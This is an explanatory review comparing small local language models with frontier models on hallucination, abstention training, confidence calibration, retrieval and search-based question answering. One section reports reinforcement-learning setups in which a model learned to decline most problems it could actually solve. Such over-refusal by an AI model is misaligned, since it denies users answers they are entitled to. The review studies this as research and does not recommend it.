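| SmolLM2 1.7B | −37.1 | −3.4 | −49.8 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.3 | +3.4 | −34.7 | −3.7 |

The penalty removed most of the damage in all six cases, which supports the argument about incentives. But a model that declined every question would have scored 0, and only the 14B model beat that score, on just one set of questions. The two 1.7B models learned to do less damage but did not learn to tell which answers were worth giving.

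### What small models lose when they learn to decline

The size of the reward for declining to answer determines how cautious a model becomes. The TruthRL method gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward r, between the two, for declining. Answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, so the threshold is 50 per cent when r is 0 and 75 per cent when r is 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, in several models, that changing this reward traded accuracy against hallucination. The setting is fixed once training ends. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty yields only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered, so a user who wants more caution needs a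 different model.

A badly chosen reward can teach a model to decline questions it could answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5B model on school mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for declining. Before training, the model was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered. When the reward for declining was too high relative to the reward for a correct answer, the trained model answered no more than 20 per cent of new problems, far fewer than it could have solved. When the reward for declining was lower, it still answered at least 60 per cent. Their analysis suggests this happens because training on one problem also shifts the model's behaviour on others, so declining can spread from problems it fails to problems it can solve.

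In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared several ways to make Qwen3 14B more selective, using one desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. The simplest was a prompt stating how confident the model had to be before answering. They also tried four versions of reinforcement learning. Two other methods left the model unchanged and filtered its answers. In one, they asked the model whether its answer was true and showed the answer only if the resulting probability, after a correction, was high enough. The other used a "selector", a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to tell right ones from wrong ones.

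The table gives results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| Method | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | NQ-Open right | NQ-Open wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Model rates its own answer | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

On TriviaQA, the selector removed almost nine tenths of the wrong answers and about two fifths of the right ones. That trade-off may suit someone who can look up whatever the model declines to answer, but it is a serious loss for someone working offline. The selector did worse on NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted it on TriviaQA, and on NQ-Open it still let through almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Declining every question would have been slightly better under their scoring rule.

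The differences between the four versions of reinforcement learning varied from one training run to the next, so the experiment does not show which of them helps. One obstacle is that a model learns only from the replies it samples, so if it answers a question every time, the penalty cannot teach it to prefer declining. The automatic grader also made the models look worse than they were, because it required an exact match. In a check of 150 replies, 40 that it had marked wrong were correct in substance.

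Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence and leave the decision to the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3 4B in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried the penalty of t/(1−t) directly, giving the model a different threshold with each mathematics problem. But the threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

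They then asked the model to give a confidence c, between 0 and 1, with each answer. A correct answer earned 2c − c² and a wrong one lost c². If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c equals q. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

Although Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics, it also became better at judging whether its factual answers were right. On SimpleQA, the probability that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56 to 70 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for xAI's much larger Grok-4 and 84 per cent for GPT-5. The typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but much worse than Grok-4's 0.31. These figures support Wu and colleagues' description of the model's calibration as on a par with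 Gemini's, but not their claim that it also matches Grok-4's.

Training left the model's accuracy unchanged at 6 per cent and did not make it cautious enough. If the trained model declined whenever its confidence was below 50 per cent, it would choose correctly between answering and declining on 54 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent if it declined every question. With the 50 per cent threshold, it would therefore still answer at least 40 per cent of the questions wrongly, about half as many as before training.

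### Is it easier for a small model to know its limits?

OpenAI argues that a small model may have an advantage in avoiding guesses. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it is enough to answer.

The example is persuasive because the small model lacks all the relevant knowledge, which is rare with factual questions. A 4B model may have learned that a bridge exists, which river it crosses and roughly how old it is, but not the year it opened. Like a large model, it then has to estimate whether its partial knowledge is enough to answer, and it has to do so more often.

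*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested how well five models of different sizes, from Ministral 3B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In the simplest version of the test, the model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". The table compares Ministral 3B with GPT-4.1. "Ranking" is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance.

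| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, Ministral 3B | Ranking, GPT-4.1 | Ranking, Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65% | 36% | 71% | 57% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 56% | 35% | 62% | 67% |
| Medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 42% | 20% | 64% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 was far more accurate, but it was clearly better at ranking its good answers above its bad ones only on the first set, and neither model did this very well. Across all five models, the smaller ones were less accurate but no worse at ranking. This supports a modest form of OpenAI's claim, that small models are not generally worse at separating their good answers from their bad ones.

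A model can also rank its answers well by confidence and still be overconfident. If it claims to be 95 per cent sure of every right answer and 90 per cent sure of every wrong one, its ranking is perfect, but its claims mislead anyone who relies on them. Small models' stated confidence matches their accuracy poorly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the typical stated confidence was between 80 and 100 per cent at every model size tested. Larger models were better calibrated only because they were right more often. This fits the view in *Second Guess* (2026) that smaller models tend to be more overconfident.

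A usable signal does not make a model decline unprompted, either, though small models can learn to do so. On AA-Omniscience, guess rates ranged from very low to very high among both small and large models. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found no significant link between size and correct abstention in 20 open models that had documents to read.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can get right

A model can hallucinate even when it has learned the relevant fact. It picks each token partly at random, so if it gives the right date a probability of 60 per cent, it will write a wrong one 40 per cent of the time.

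Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) collected many such cases in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. They asked ten base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters about the 2020 and 2022 editions of 100 recurring events. Each model answered each of the 200 prompts 150 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers. The same model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same prompt.

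Ricco and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They kept only prompts to which a model had given several correct answers, because they wanted to study errors that occur when the knowledge is present. That selection ensures that such cases appear and leaves out questions the model could never answer. The models had also not been trained as assistants, and such training might have made them more consistent or taught them to decline. And a few correct answers out of 150 do not prove that a model has stored a fact, since it will sometimes guess right when a question has only a handful of plausible answers.

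Ricco and colleagues found that right answers to a prompt tended to resemble one another in meaning more than wrong ones did. Once they had labelled 30 to 50 answers, their software could sort the rest with an F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, above 90 per cent. Labelling that many answers is impractical for someone at home checking a single date, but asking a local model the same question several times, in separate conversations, is a simpler substitute. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right because, as Terven and colleagues note, a model can make the same mistake consistently.

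## Can a small model use the documents that retrieval supplies?

A small model can usually use retrieved documents, but less reliably than a large model. Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's input, so a small model can answer questions about facts it never stored. But the model still has to read those documents correctly and detect when they don't contain the answer. Small models misread documents more often than large ones. Many small models also invent an answer when the documents don't contain one, as do some very large models.

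The most negative result is in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), which found that ordinary retrieval made small models less accurate overall. Its method probably exaggerates the problem, and other tests of similar models suggest that retrieval improves accuracy.

### From a folder of documents to an answer

Suppose someone keeps household papers in a folder on a laptop and asks a local model, "When does the warranty on my boiler run out?" The installer's invoice lists the installation date as 14 May 2022, and the manufacturer's leaflet lists a seven-year warranty from installation, so the right answer is May 2029. The folder also holds a leaflet for the previous boiler, which had a five-year warranty.

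The software first splits each document into passages, because a whole folder rarely fits in the context window. Pandey used passages of 100 words. Splitting can separate a statement from the words that give it meaning. If "The warranty lasts seven years" falls in one passage and the boiler's model name in the one before, the passage about the warranty doesn't show which boiler it covers. Tables are especially vulnerable, since a row of figures means little without its column headings. To address this, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the headings in every piece of a long table in *Sufficient Context*.

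Next, the software searches the passages. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, and rare words count for more. It will miss the leaflet if the question says "warranty" and the leaflet says only "guarantee". Embedding search uses a separate small model to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers (1,024 per list in Pandey's study). Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so this search can match "guarantee" with "warranty". It can also pick the old boiler's leaflet by mistake, because its text means almost the same as the new one's.

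Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. A common method scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + its position) from each list. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). Merging doesn't always help. In Pandey's tests, embedding search put a passage containing the answer in the top five for 28 per cent of the questions in one set and 21 per cent in the other, while the merged ranking did so for 25 and 20 per cent. On the boiler question, the invoice may come twentieth because it never uses the word "warranty", and the software passes only the first few passages to the model.

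The software then joins the instructions, the chosen passages and the question into one long text, which may not fit in the context window. Programs for running local models often set this window to a few thousand tokens by default to save memory, even when the model can handle far more. Some cut off whatever exceeds the limit without warning. The missing part could be the leaflet, or the instruction to answer only from the documents, and the user blames the model for the wrong answer. To check for this, the user can put made-up passwords at several points in a long document and ask for them. If the model can't find one, the program may have cut the text, and a larger window in the settings may solve the problem.

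Finally, the model generates its answer. The passages make some words more probable but don't guarantee that the answer will match them. The model may use the old boiler's five years, add seven to 2022 incorrectly, or give a typical warranty period that it learned in training. It may also answer that the information is insufficient, even though both papers are in the prompt.

### A test with the answer in the passage

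A wrong date looks the same to the user whichever step failed. Pandey tried to isolate the last step, the model's use of the retrieved text, by giving models passages guaranteed to contain the answer.

The main experiment used four models at 4 bits: SmolLM2 360M, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and half from HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from two articles. Each model first answered without documents, and Pandey sorted the questions into those it got right ("known") and the rest ("unknown"). The model then answered with passages from embedding search, and again with a passage containing the answer at the top. Pandey's collection had such a passage for 756 of the questions, and the main results cover only those.

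| Share answered correctly | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions, ordinary search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions, guaranteed passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions, ordinary search | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known questions, guaranteed passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

When given a passage guaranteed to contain the answer, the 7B model correctly answered only 14.6 per cent of the questions it had got wrong on its own. It also got wrong 41.6 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without the passage. The 360M model got wrong all the questions it had previously answered correctly, but there were only 11 of them.

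To find the overall effect, Pandey weighted the gains and losses by the share of questions in each group. The 7B model knew 18.5 per cent of the answers, so the calculation for ordinary search is

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

and for guaranteed passages it is

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2 points.

Even on Pandey's figures, the same calculation shows that better passages turn a small loss into a small gain. The 1.5B model loses 1.6 points and the 3B model loses 1.9 with ordinary search, but they gain 4.0 and 4.9 points with guaranteed passages.

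The weights need correcting because the 18.5 per cent appears to refer to all 1,000 questions, while the gains and losses come from the 756. The published percentages imply that the 7B model answered 166 of the 756 without documents, 128 with ordinary search and 183 with guaranteed passages. The net effects are therefore −5.0 and +2.2 points, slightly worse for retrieval but in the same directions as before.

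Pandey also tested Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions, but only with ordinary search. Its accuracy fell from 24 per cent without passages to between 16.5 and 17.5 per cent with them. Changing the instructions barely helped the 3B model. When told to use the passages only if they helped, it got 12.5 per cent of 200 questions right, compared with 12 per cent under the original instructions and 19.5 per cent without passages.

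### Why 14.6 per cent is probably too low

Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Asked "When was the Eiffel Tower built?", the 3B model answered that construction ran from 1887 to 1889. The scoring software marked this wrong because the reference answer is 1889. Pandey estimates that looser matching would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6 per cent to about 21 per cent.

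Exact matching can also exaggerate the loss of known answers. A question counts as known only if the model, working without documents, gave the answer in exactly the right form. If the passages then lead it to write the same answer as a full sentence, the software records a loss. The marking method made a large difference when Joren and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 27B. On HotpotQA questions with enough information in the documents, the model scored 40.7 per cent when software looked for the reference answer anywhere in the reply, and 64.1 per cent when another language model judged the meaning.

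A more serious problem is that Pandey guaranteed only that a passage contained the words of the answer, not that it stated the fact. Any passage containing "Denmark" would qualify for the question "What country is the Jutland Peninsula in?" The collection held about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia, chosen by article title, so the article on a question's subject would usually be missing. Yet Pandey found a matching passage for 76 per cent of the questions. Many of those passages must have come from articles on other subjects, and some probably mentioned the answer only in passing.

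Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and a model that says it can't answer from such a passage is right. Refusals made up 24 per cent of the 7B model's failures when the passage was guaranteed to contain the answer, and a refusal is not a hallucination. Pandey reports that removing the lowest-scoring 15 per cent of passages changed accuracy by no more than about one point, but this offers little reassurance if incidental mentions were much more common than that.

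Sorting the questions by a single run is another problem, because a correct answer may have been a lucky guess that the model would lose after any change in wording. Pandey did not reword the known questions and ask them again without documents, so the experiment can't show how many of the losses were due to the passages. The sorting also exaggerates the gains on unknown questions for the same reason. It doesn't distort the net figures, which count all the questions together.

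The small collection also explains much of the 3-point loss with ordinary search, since the top five passages contained the answer to only about a quarter of the questions. Someone whose documents do contain the answers should expect a better result.

The models date from 2024. Quantization may have reduced their accuracy a little, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, since the 16-bit Llama also did worse with documents.

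Joren and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral 7B, another model of that generation. They gave it five short Wikipedia passages for each HotpotQA question and 20 for each MuSiQue question, which requires combining two to four facts. A language model graded the answers.

| Questions | Documents | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Supplied | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
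| MuSiQue | None | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Supplied | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |

The retrieved documents raised accuracy by 15 points on one set and 22 on the other. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 65 to 49 per cent on HotpotQA and from 91 to 67 per cent on MuSiQue. A 7B model from 2024 could therefore benefit from retrieval, though about half or more of its answers were still wrong.

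Pandey's warning that documents can disrupt an answer still deserves attention. In a smaller test, on questions where the search found the answer, the 3B model got 27 per cent right with the passages and 37 per cent without them. Exact-match scoring may explain part of that difference, but nobody has measured how much.

### When the passages hold only part of the answer

Joren and colleagues call a set of documents "sufficient" if it contains enough information for a definite answer. The boiler leaflet alone is relevant but insufficient, because it does not give the installation date.

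Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give another example in a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that only explains what the error means is insufficient because it doesn't name the laboratory, while a passage that names CERN is sufficient. The CERN story is a myth, but the definition of sufficiency doesn't require the documents to be true.

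Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and tested five models. In the table, the replies not counted as right or wrong are those in which the model declined to answer.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3% | 10% | 37% |
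| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 18% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 25% | 10% | 35% |

Gemma is the only one of these models that people can run at home. It gave more wrong answers than any of the others when the documents were sufficient, but slightly fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude when the documents were insufficient. Each group has only 50 to 65 questions, so a single reply changes a percentage by nearly two points, and the small differences are weak evidence.

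Larger sets of questions show a bigger gap between small and frontier models in reading documents. The next table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly when the documents contained enough information to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether they did, a task on which it agreed with human labels 93 per cent of the time. FreshQA contains questions whose answers change over time.

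| Questions with sufficient documents | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 83% | 83% | 74% | 23% |
| FreshQA | 89% | 89% | 73% | 28% |

Gemma nearly matched the frontier models on HotpotQA but fell far behind on the other two sets. Joren and colleagues attribute its better result to HotpotQA's shorter documents. The number of facts a model must combine may also matter, since MuSiQue questions can require as many as four.

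A user can shorten the input without losing many answers. Cutting the documents from 10,000 to 6,000 tokens barely changed how many questions they had enough information to answer, and cutting them to 2,000 reduced the number only modestly. For a small model, a few well-chosen passages are probably better than everything the search returns.

Adding documents also makes models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent, and GPT-4o's only from 34 to 31 per cent. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents makes a model more confident. Of the questions a model no longer declines, it answers some correctly and others incorrectly.

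Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly without documents, and 66.1 per cent wrongly when its documents didn't contain enough information to answer. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because the second figure covers only the questions for which the documents were insufficient, and those are likely to be harder. The effect also depends on how often a model declines to answer without documents. Mistral 7B rarely declined HotpotQA questions even then, so there were few abstentions that adding documents could turn into errors.

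When the retrieved documents are incomplete, frontier models have an advantage because they can supply missing facts from memory. On MuSiQue questions with insufficient documents, GPT-4o answered 61 per cent correctly and Gemma 10 per cent. On HotpotQA the figures were 60 and 38 per cent. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's cast but not the sitcom role, so a model had to know it already. Some of the other correct answers were probably lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Retrieval therefore makes up for a small model's missing facts only when the search finds all of them.

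Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline by training it on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer. The trained versions declined at most 2.2 per cent of questions, fewer than the untrained model. A separate filter worked better, withholding doubtful answers based on the answering model's confidence and a 24B model's judgement of whether the documents were sufficient. At the most cautious settings, it raised the accuracy of the answers Gemma gave on HotpotQA by more than 10 points compared with filtering by confidence alone, but it did not help on MuSiQue. A computer that can only just run a 7B model would also struggle to run the 24B checker.

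Another remedy is to keep searching until the system has sufficient information. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that does this after breaking a complex question into parts. But more searching can't correct a model's misreading of the documents. In slides for a talk on the *Sufficient Context* research, Rashtchian listed getting small models to answer accurately from sufficient documents as an open problem that "should be feasible" to solve.

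### Inventing answers from long documents

People with only a few documents can skip the search and paste in the full text. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a test of how well models use text supplied this way. Software fills a database with invented facts, such as the landlords, tenants and rents in a set of leases, then writes documents from it. No model can have learned these facts in training, and the software can check the replies against the database without a language model as judge.

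Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the test on 35 open models of 1 to 480 billion parameters. Some questions can be answered from a single document. Others are traps that ask about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The table shows selected results for models given 32,000 tokens of documents. "2507" marks the July 2025 update of Qwen3 4B.

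| Model | Facts found in a single document | Trap questions given an invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 88% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 27% |
| GLM 4.5 | 98% | 2% |

The updated 4B model found 88 per cent of the facts in a long text, far better than Pandey's 14.6 per cent. It is a newer model, and Roig's documents do state the facts.

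Larger models in a family were generally better at finding facts, but size had a less consistent effect on how often they invented answers. The update to Qwen3 4B cut its invention rate from 57 to 26 per cent. The 235B model, with nearly sixty times as many parameters, had a rate only 6 points lower than the updated 4B. Llama 3.1 70B found 90 per cent of the facts but invented answers to more than half of the trap questions. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts invention better than its size does, and that resistance to it comes from training. Closed-book guess rates follow much the same pattern.

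Roig overstates the case by calling the Llama family's rate high "regardless of size", since the 405B model invented far fewer answers than the 8B one. Even at each model's best temperature, every model with 35 billion parameters or fewer invented answers to at least 20 per cent of trap questions, while all seven models with rates below 10 per cent had at least 80 billion parameters. The smallest of those seven, Qwen3 Next 80B, had a rate of 7 per cent. At 4 bits it would need roughly 50 to 60 GB of memory, which is too much for a consumer graphics card but would fit on a 128 GB laptop like Willison's.

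These rates apply only to trap questions. Suppose the documents lack the answers to 10 of a user's 100 questions. The updated 4B model would invent answers to about three of those 10 and fail on about 11 of the other 90. For this user, failing to find facts that are in the documents would be the bigger problem.

Questions that draw on several documents are harder still. Qwen3 14B answered 83 per cent of the single-document questions correctly but only 44 per cent of those that required it to count, add or compare across documents, such as finding the total rent from a landlord's leases. Asking a small model for each rent separately and adding them with a calculator is safer.

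Models can accept far more text than they can use reliably, and almost every model tested did worse with longer input. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, only a 1B model with very low scores improved. The updated Qwen3 4B's overall accuracy fell from 79 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 60 per cent at 128,000 and 52 per cent at 200,000, although its share of invented answers stayed between 26 and 31 per cent. At 200,000 tokens, the accuracy of GLM 4.6, a much larger model, fell from 93 to 38 per cent, and it invented answers to 72 per cent of the trap questions, up from 7 per cent.

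People running a local model can also set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. A common recommendation for factual work is zero. That setting gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of Roig's comparisons, usually by a small margin, but higher settings produced fewer invented answers slightly more than half the time. Zero can also make replies run on without finishing when the documents are long. At 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at zero, compared with 2 per cent at a temperature of 1. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise.

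Roig tested only open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The results therefore show how size and training affect open models, but not how far current local models lag behind current cloud services.

### Why summarising is easier

Small models compare much better with frontier models when they only have to summarise. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, runs a public leaderboard for this task. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, with instructions to use only the text supplied. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarise don't count towards its hallucination rate.

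When Vectara introduced the current version of the board in late 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 3.3 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models. IBM's Granite 4, an open family whose largest model then had 32 billion parameters, had a slightly higher rate. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all had rates above 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6 per cent. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* had earlier reported a low rate on the original board for a 7B model, though the model was Intel's own.

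Summarising an article is easier than answering a question because everything the model needs is in the article. The model can choose which points to include and leave out a sentence it can't interpret, whereas a question requires a specific fact. Summarising also seldom requires the model to detect that information is missing. For example, a model summarising the boiler leaflet can repeat that the warranty lasts seven years from installation. To work out when the warranty ends, it also needs the installation date from the invoice and has to add seven years. If the invoice is missing, it has to detect that it can't answer.

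The Granite family came near the top of Vectara's summarisation leaderboard, but the three Granite 4.0 models in Roig's study invented answers to between 43 and 79 per cent of trap questions. A local model chosen for its good summaries could therefore be poor at answering questions about the same documents.

Vectara's results do not show that frontier models read less accurately than small ones. Its instructions forbid inference and outside knowledge, so even a true addition can count as a hallucination. True additions may explain some of the high rates among models that reason before they answer, although Vectara does not report how many additions were false.

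The ranking also depends on the judge. Vectara developed a different automatic judge for a second leaderboard because existing detection methods had limitations, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). That leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Selected results in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) give Mistral Small 24B a hallucination rate of 17.0 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 20.7 per cent for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B and 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By this measure, a model that fits on a home computer came close to some frontier models of its time but was well behind the best.

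## Does search bring small models level with frontier models?

Search brings a good small model close to a frontier model on simple factual questions, but small models usually stay well behind on questions that take many searches. A small model that can search usually beats a frontier model that can't, although the frontier model is usually ahead when both can search.

Retrieval can make up for having fewer parameters. In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind introduced RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters that retrieved passages from a database of two trillion tokens as it generated text. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In 2022, Izacard and colleagues at Meta introduced Atlas, a retrieval model with 11 billion parameters. After training on 64 example questions, it answered 42 per cent of the Natural Questions benchmark correctly, about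 three points more than a model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues showed that retrieval helps most with questions about obscure subjects. They tested models on roughly 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones on famous subjects but only slightly better on obscure ones, where much smaller models with retrieval outperformed them. On famous subjects, the retrieved passages sometimes caused a model to answer incorrectly when it had been right without them.

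RETRO and Atlas could retrieve documents, but the larger models they were compared with could not. Cloud assistants can now search the web too, so a fair comparison today gives both models search.

### Jan-nano, a 4B model trained to search

*Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes a small model built to find facts instead of storing them. Dao and Vu trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning on 10,325 multi-step questions from MuSiQue. During training, the model used a simulated search engine on the developers' own server. One tool returned up to ten results with 150-character previews, and another fetched a full document, so the model could learn to read the previews before choosing what to open. Training first rewarded both correct answers and proper tool use, then mainly correct answers.

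Dao and Vu then tested the model on SimpleQA, giving it real Google results through a service called Serper. The model's 128k version accepts longer input.

| Model | Search | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, before search training | Yes | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek, 671B | Yes | 78.2% |
| Jan-nano | Yes | 80.7% |
| Jan-nano 128k | Yes | 83.2% |

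According to Wu and colleagues' figures, Qwen3 4B answered only about 6 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. Search raised that to 59.2 per cent, and training in how to search added another 24 points. With search, the trained model did far better than GPT-4.5 did from memory.

Jan-nano's five-point lead over DeepSeek is weaker evidence because, as Dao and Vu caution, differences in search tools and test set-ups may affect the comparison. Jan-nano was also trained on tool calls in one format, and it did worse in a framework that required Python code instead. Haas and colleagues noted that frontier models with search score nearly 100 per cent on the cleaned-up SimpleQA Verified, so even Jan-nano's best result is probably at least 10 points behind.

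Some of Jan-nano's errors came after a successful search. Dao and Vu saw it open the right document and then reason about it wrongly, which they suspect is a limit of a 4B model. It also tended to stop reading when it came to something familiar. Other errors came from bugs in the search software, which Dao and Vu left in place to keep the test conservative. They estimate that a repaired version could exceed 85 per cent.

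### The claim of 95 per cent on one graphics card

Local Deep Research is a free program that lets a local or cloud model run a series of searches and write up the results. Its project description, reproduced on releasealert.dev's *LearningCircuit/local-deep-research* page, claims a score of about 95 per cent on SimpleQA and gives the example of Qwen3.6 27B on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

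Local Deep Research's own records, *ldr benchmarks*, support the score. They include these SimpleQA runs from 2026, which all used Serper as the search engine.

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 287 of 300 | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, later run | 474 of 500 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 182 of 200 | 91.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 271 of 300 | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 295 of 346 | 85.3% |
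| Qwen3 4B | 37 of 50 | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 219 of 300 | 73.0% |

With 500 questions, the margin of error puts the score between about 92.5 and 96.4 per cent. The bigger weakness is that Qwen3.6 27B marked its own answers. Local Deep Research says its graders misjudge about 1 per cent of replies, but its default grader is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 27B model grading its own answers may be more lenient. Volunteers submit the results, and the project does not repeat the runs.

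The records don't list the hardware, so they don't confirm that the tests ran on a 3090. They list a context window of only about 19,000 to 20,000 tokens for the 27B model, which would suit a card with little spare memory. An older version of the project description, preserved on ecosyste.ms, attributed the same score of about 95 per cent to GPT-4.1 mini, a cloud model.

A score in the low nineties or above is still plausible, given that Jan-nano reached 83 per cent with about a seventh of the parameters. The 27B model took about two minutes per question with search, whereas a model answering from memory takes seconds. The records include no current frontier model in the same set-up, so they can't show how much of the gap remains.

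### Why SimpleQA becomes easy

SimpleQA tests memory, and search removes most of the difficulty. Its questions usually name their subject and ask for one fact. Someone who searches for "IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award 2010 recipient" has a good chance of finding the answer, Michio Sugeno, on the first page they open. The question writers also took their answers from web pages, so nearly all the answers were online when OpenAI built the test, and most probably still are.

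Because the answer key is public, a search can also return a copy of the benchmark. The model would then score a point without finding the fact in an independent source.

Even on easy questions, a bare search tool can help a large model more than a small one. In *EffGen* (2026), giving Qwen2.5 models access to DuckDuckGo raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 4 to 8 per cent for the 1.5B model and from 14 to 38 per cent for the 32B model. EffGen's own software did better with the same search engine by enforcing a format for queries, organising the results and rewording queries that found nothing.

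Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters also changed a correct answer after retrieval 11 to 13 per cent of the time, compared with less than 4 per cent for those with 14 and 32 billion. These models date from 2024, and Jan-nano's far higher score suggests that training and better software can overcome much of the problem.

### Giving both models the same search tool

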